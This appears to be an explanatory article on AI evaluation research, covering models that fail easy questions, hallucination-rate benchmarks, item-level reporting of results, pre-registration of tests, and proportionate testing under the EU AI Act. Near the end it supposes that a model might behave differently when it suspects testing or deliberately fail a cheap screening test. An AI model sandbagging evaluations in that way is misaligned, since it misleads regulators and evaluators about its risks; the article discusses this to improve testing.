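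Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues had anticipated the complaint about o1. Their online document, linked from the study's code, gives dozens of examples from o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B, then Meta's largest model. In one, o1-preview unscrambled "electroluminescence" (difficulty about 99 on the anagram curve above) but turned the letters of "yummy" (about 32) into "mummy". In other examples, o1 models spent more than 100 seconds on a question from the hardest 1% and then gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

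The authors call these examples anecdotal. The examples show that the newer models could still fail on easy questions, but not how often they did. Haya's informal trial points the other way, but it doesn't establish how often the models fail either. Both could be right if o1 made far fewer errors but still made some that nobody would expect. The university's press release stated that the problems "remain problematic" for o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is a stronger claim than this evidence supports.

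### Developments since 2024

The study covers only models from 2020 to 2023. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has newer measurements of avoidance. In November 2025 it introduced AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of difficult factual questions that penalises wrong answers. Artificial Analysis (2025) argued, much as the *Nature* paper had, that ordinary scoring encourages models to attempt every question. If wrong answers carry no penalty, a guess with a 25% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one, the same guess loses half a point on average, so the model should decline to answer. At the benchmark's launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one.

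Artificial Analysis also reports a "hallucination rate", which its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct. It measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer correctly, and is nearly the same as the ultracrepidarianism ratio.

Leading models now differ widely on this. In October 2026, the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. OpenAI's models have guessed much more often, though they have improved. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate at maximum effort had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. These two figures are not directly comparable with the Gemini figures because they predate a revision of the test that removed questions that had become too easy.

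More capable models therefore don't necessarily guess more, but the trade-off that the *Nature* study described remains. In October, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy on the test, with 68% of answers correct, and a net score of 46. The net score appears to be the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which would mean that about 22% of Fable's answers were wrong and that it guessed on roughly 70% of the questions it couldn't answer correctly. By the same arithmetic, Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and only 5% wrong, for a higher net score of 54. Someone who can easily check the answers might still prefer Fable because it gets more of them right.

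None of this measures difficulty concordance. AA-Omniscience has no scale of human difficulty and by design excludes easy questions, which matter most for finding a safe zone. The closest newer evidence, the work on assessors in *General Scales* and *PredictaBoard*, covers only models from early 2025 or before. Nobody appears to have repeated the 2024 measurements on the leading models of 2026. Mistakes like "mummy" are probably much rarer now, but it is unknown how rare they are on questions that people find easy.

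## How should AI tests be reported, and how much testing may regulators require?

Outside researchers could look for failures on easy questions if developers published a model's result on every test question, but developers rarely do. In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues (2023) called on researchers and companies to publish these results. The short article appeared in *Science* in April and has 16 authors, with Ryan Burnell of Cambridge first and Schellaert second.

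Their main example is a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy. A later breakdown showed that it misclassified 34.5% of darker-skinned women but 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. The overall figure also depended on whose faces were in the test. The same program would have scored much higher on light-skinned faces alone.

Overall scores can also mislead people who compare AI with human experts. In one study of breast cancer screening, an AI system did better overall than six radiologists but missed several cancers that all six had found. A hospital that saw only the totals might replace its radiologists, but seeing the individual cases would give it a reason to keep them.

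Burnell and colleagues recommend that researchers break down their results by features likely to affect performance, such as skin type, and explain how they calculated any average. They also recommend that benchmark designers deliberately vary these features and label each instance with them, and that researchers release every recorded result for every instance, along with the labels. Others could then use the data to check for a bias the original team hadn't considered, or to train an assessor.

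Labelling instances by hand is slow, and somebody has to clean, document and maintain the files. Researchers fear that others will find flaws in their systems or beat them to a publication. Breaking down results can also produce false positives. If a researcher makes 20 comparisons between groups that don't differ, a standard 5% significance test will flag one on average. The article advises testing many varied instances, correcting for the number of comparisons and choosing the features in advance. It also suggests that funders make releasing results a condition of grants.

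The article allows exceptions for privacy and practical constraints, but it doesn't discuss the risk that published test questions will enter the training data of later models. Government evaluators now take this risk seriously. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default but advises evaluators to keep part of each test private, along with anything that would help someone misuse a model. An evaluator could still publish the score and labels for each private question, but outsiders would be unable to look for patterns that nobody had labelled.

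### Has reporting changed?

Burnell and colleagues cited a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI venues fully reported their results. Newer audits measure different things but also find large gaps.

*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) examined claims that a compressed model, a smaller and cheaper version of an existing one, performs as well as the original. None of the 16 sources had released the instance results for the tests behind its claim, although three had released them for other tests. Without the instance results, outsiders can't check whether two models that both score 80% fail on the same questions. The compressed model might have lost ten correct answers and gained ten others. Storage is hardly an obstacle, since the results for a benchmark of a few thousand questions would take up only a few megabytes.

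*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader audit of about 102,000 published results. It found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric lacked at least one basic setting needed to rerun the test, such as the maximum answer length. Only one party had reported results for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs. These figures may somewhat overstate the problem, because some results came from leaderboards, which can omit details that an accompanying paper gives.

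In *Every Eval Ever*, Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) introduced a common file format and a public database for sharing test results, with an optional file for results on individual questions. They cite the 2023 article and describe such data as still rare. In one trial, they reran three models on 14 benchmarks and compared the scores question by question with the published ones. On one benchmark, the Pythia models' published answers were empty and had scored zero, while the rerun produced real answers with low scores. From the average score alone, this technical fault would have looked like a lack of ability.

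Another team built OpenEval, a collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models, to support its case in *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026). The newsletter *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) credits Burnell and colleagues with making that case earlier and describes reusing expensive, complicated tests of AI agents as the main challenge now.

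Even complete results can mislead if a developer runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the eight most flattering. Since moving to the AI Office, Schellaert has worked on this problem with Carro, Burnell and seven others, co-writing *PREP-Eval*, a protocol for planning and reporting tests. *PREP-Eval* notes that the largest developers say little in recent reports about why they chose their benchmarks or whether they ran others. The protocol borrows pre-registration from medicine and psychology. Evaluators file their goals, methods and planned analysis in a time-stamped register before they collect any data, and afterwards explain where they departed from the plan.

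A developer could still run the tests in secret and register the plan later. Carro and colleagues expect public registration to discourage this, because outsiders may ask for changes to the plan. The protocol also permits private registration, which lacks that safeguard. The manuscript applies the protocol to six example cases but doesn't test whether it reduces selective reporting.

### Usefulness to a particular person

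Benchmarks usually ignore the effort a person needs to get a good answer. In *Your Prompt is My Command* (2023), Schellaert, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues argue that this effort should count. The paper, on which Schellaert is the first of ten authors, concerns large models that people steer with prompts made of text, images or sound. Schellaert and colleagues see these models as tools that extend a person's thinking, much as a notebook or calculator does. They want to judge the person and the tool together, whereas researchers often call a system general if it succeeds at many tasks on its own.

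They call the quality they want to measure "human-centred generality". A system has it for a given user if that user can complete a wide range of tasks that matter to them, using the commands they would normally give and with worthwhile results for the effort. If a model can do a task but the user never finds a prompt that works, the ability is of no use to that user. The paper's formula, with M for the model, is

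V_h(M) = Σ P(t | h) · P(p | t, h, M) · v_h(M, t, p)

The sum runs over all tasks t and prompts p. The first term is the probability that user h needs the task, and the second is the probability that the user writes that prompt for it. The last term, v, is the value of the result minus drawbacks such as the effort of writing the prompt and checking the answer, and any harm from errors.

In an invented example, a model saves ten minutes on a letter if the prompt is good and wastes two if the prompt is poor. On calculations it always wastes five minutes, because the user has to redo them to be sure. A clerk's tasks are 90% letters and 10% calculations, and the clerk writes good prompts for 80% of the letters. The average gain is 0.9 × (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 2) − 0.1 × 5, or about 6.3 minutes per task. A bookkeeper uses the same model, with the same benchmark scores, but has half letters and half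 calculations and writes good prompts half the time. The bookkeeper loses an average of half a minute per task.

It matters a great deal how easy an answer is to check. Schellaert and colleagues mention pictures of avocado-shaped chairs, which are hard to make by hand but easy to check at a glance. A drug dose is a much worse case because a mistake could be dangerous.

The idea is persuasive, but the formula measures usefulness more than generality. Someone who needs only one task would give a high score to a tool that does nothing else, even though the definition calls for a wide range. The paper also doesn't calculate V for any real user. That would require studying what people need and how they write prompts, and the results would change as users learn and developers update their models. The paper acknowledges that tests without users are cheaper and still informative. Some of its suggestions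 cost much less than a full study, such as asking the same question in several ways (the *Nature* study used 15 phrasings) and publishing the prompts that testers tried.

### Testing duties under EU law

Better reporting depends largely on goodwill. Melanie Mitchell, a co-author of the 2023 *Science* article, told the Santa Fe Institute that changing publication practices would not be enough because so much AI development happens in industry. Mitchell suggested that regulatory approval, like that for medical products, might be the next step.

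The EU AI Act has no such approval procedure for general-purpose AI models, but it does require testing. Providers of the most advanced models have had to evaluate them for systemic risks since August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. A code of practice adds detail for companies that sign it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories must set out before a model's release what will trigger an evaluation, and judge whether the risks are acceptable before they proceed.

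To work out how much testing is enough, Mougan and colleagues draw on proportionality, the principle of EU law that a measure must be suitable, necessary and balanced. Their 2026 *Science* article grew out of workshops at the AI Office, and co-author Hernández-Orallo describes it as "led by the EU AI Office", but its 22 authors write in a personal capacity. The first two authors contributed equally and the other 20 are listed alphabetically, so Schellaert's place at the end of the list doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

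A test is suitable if it provides enough information about the risk in question. The article gives four criteria for judging this:

- A realistic test reflects the conditions of actual use, including incomplete information and human behaviour.
- A sensitive test can detect meaningful changes in performance, so it must be neither so easy that every model passes nor so hard that every model fails.
- A specific test measures something that matters to the risk, such as a skill needed for one stage of a cyberattack.
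- A rigorous test follows the standards of measurement science, including validity and reliability.

These are matters of degree, and the article leaves the required level to case-by-case decisions with scientific advice.

A test is necessary if no other test provides at least as much information with a lower burden. The burden includes the money, time and computing power needed to develop and run the test, as well as its intrusiveness, such as when evaluators need access to sensitive parts of a model. A provider can therefore object to a test by pointing to a less burdensome one that is at least as informative.

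Suppose a regulator could choose among five tests and needed at least 30 points of information on some agreed scale. The figures are invented.

| Test | Information | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | €5,000 |
| B | 40 | €20,000 |
| C | 55 | €150,000 |
| D | 60 | €100,000 |
| E | 90 | €600,000 |

Test A is unsuitable because it provides too little information. Test C is unnecessary because D provides more information for less money. The remaining tests, B, D and E, lie on a Pareto frontier, where more information always comes with a higher burden. In the article's own diagram, each testing method is a curve, because evaluators can make a method more informative and more expensive, for instance by using more samples.

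The regulator balances by choosing a point on the frontier, weighing the information from a test against its burden. The choice depends on how dangerous the model seems, how certain that estimate is, and how large the provider is, since €600,000 is a much heavier burden for a small company than for a large one. Self-imposed constraints count for less, so a company that schedules a release for next week would have a weak case for skipping a test that takes a month.

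### Starting with cheap tests

Mougan and colleagues propose testing in tiers, starting with cheap tests such as multiple-choice questions. If the model clearly fails even a simplified version of a dangerous task, evaluators may be able to rule out a high risk and stop. If it passes, or the result is unclear, they move on to more realistic and expensive tests until they are confident enough in their estimate of the risk. The code of practice similarly makes more extensive evaluations depend on the results of lighter ones.

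With the invented prices above, running B before E costs €20,000 if B settles the matter and €620,000 if it doesn't. Screening saves money on average as long as B settles more than one case in 30. This low threshold matters because the duty to test for systemic risk applies only to the most advanced models, which are the least likely to fail an easy test.

The article applies the approach to three cybersecurity benchmarks. HonestCyberEval is cheap to set up and run, but it gives the model so much help that passing is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to real working conditions and distinguishes better between levels of ability, but it requires setting up several computer systems. CyberGym covers the most cases and gives the most statistically reliable results, but appears to be the most expensive. A regulator might require HonestCyberEval by default and one of the others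 if there were signs of higher risk.

All three methods contribute to the frontier, so the necessity test eliminates none of them and officials have to choose by balancing. The comparison contains no figures for cost or information, so the example shows how officials could organise their reasoning, but not that two officials would reach the same decision.

The authors explain that informational value has no single measure, because one test may reveal more than another about one aspect of a risk but less about a different aspect. They call for a set of measures that takes uncertainty into account, and they accept that a "normative judgment" will remain. This limits how far the proposal can help a company predict which tests it will face. The precautionary principle, which also binds EU authorities, adds to the uncertainty because it favours continued testing until confidence is adequate, and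 nobody has defined "adequate" in numbers.

Realism is also harder to achieve if a model suspects it is being tested, because it may then behave differently than in real use. The tiered procedure relies on failure being informative, so evaluators could stop too early if a model deliberately did badly on a cheap screening test.

The proposal is still an improvement on choosing tests by habit or popularity, since it makes a regulator explain what a test will reveal and why a less burdensome one would not be enough. To allow such comparisons, Mougan and colleagues ask researchers to document the burden and effectiveness of their tests. Current reporting falls well short of that. In the audit by Reuel and colleagues, every result from a benchmark for AI agents lacked both the evaluation plan and the limits set on the run. A regulator would need both to compare such tests.
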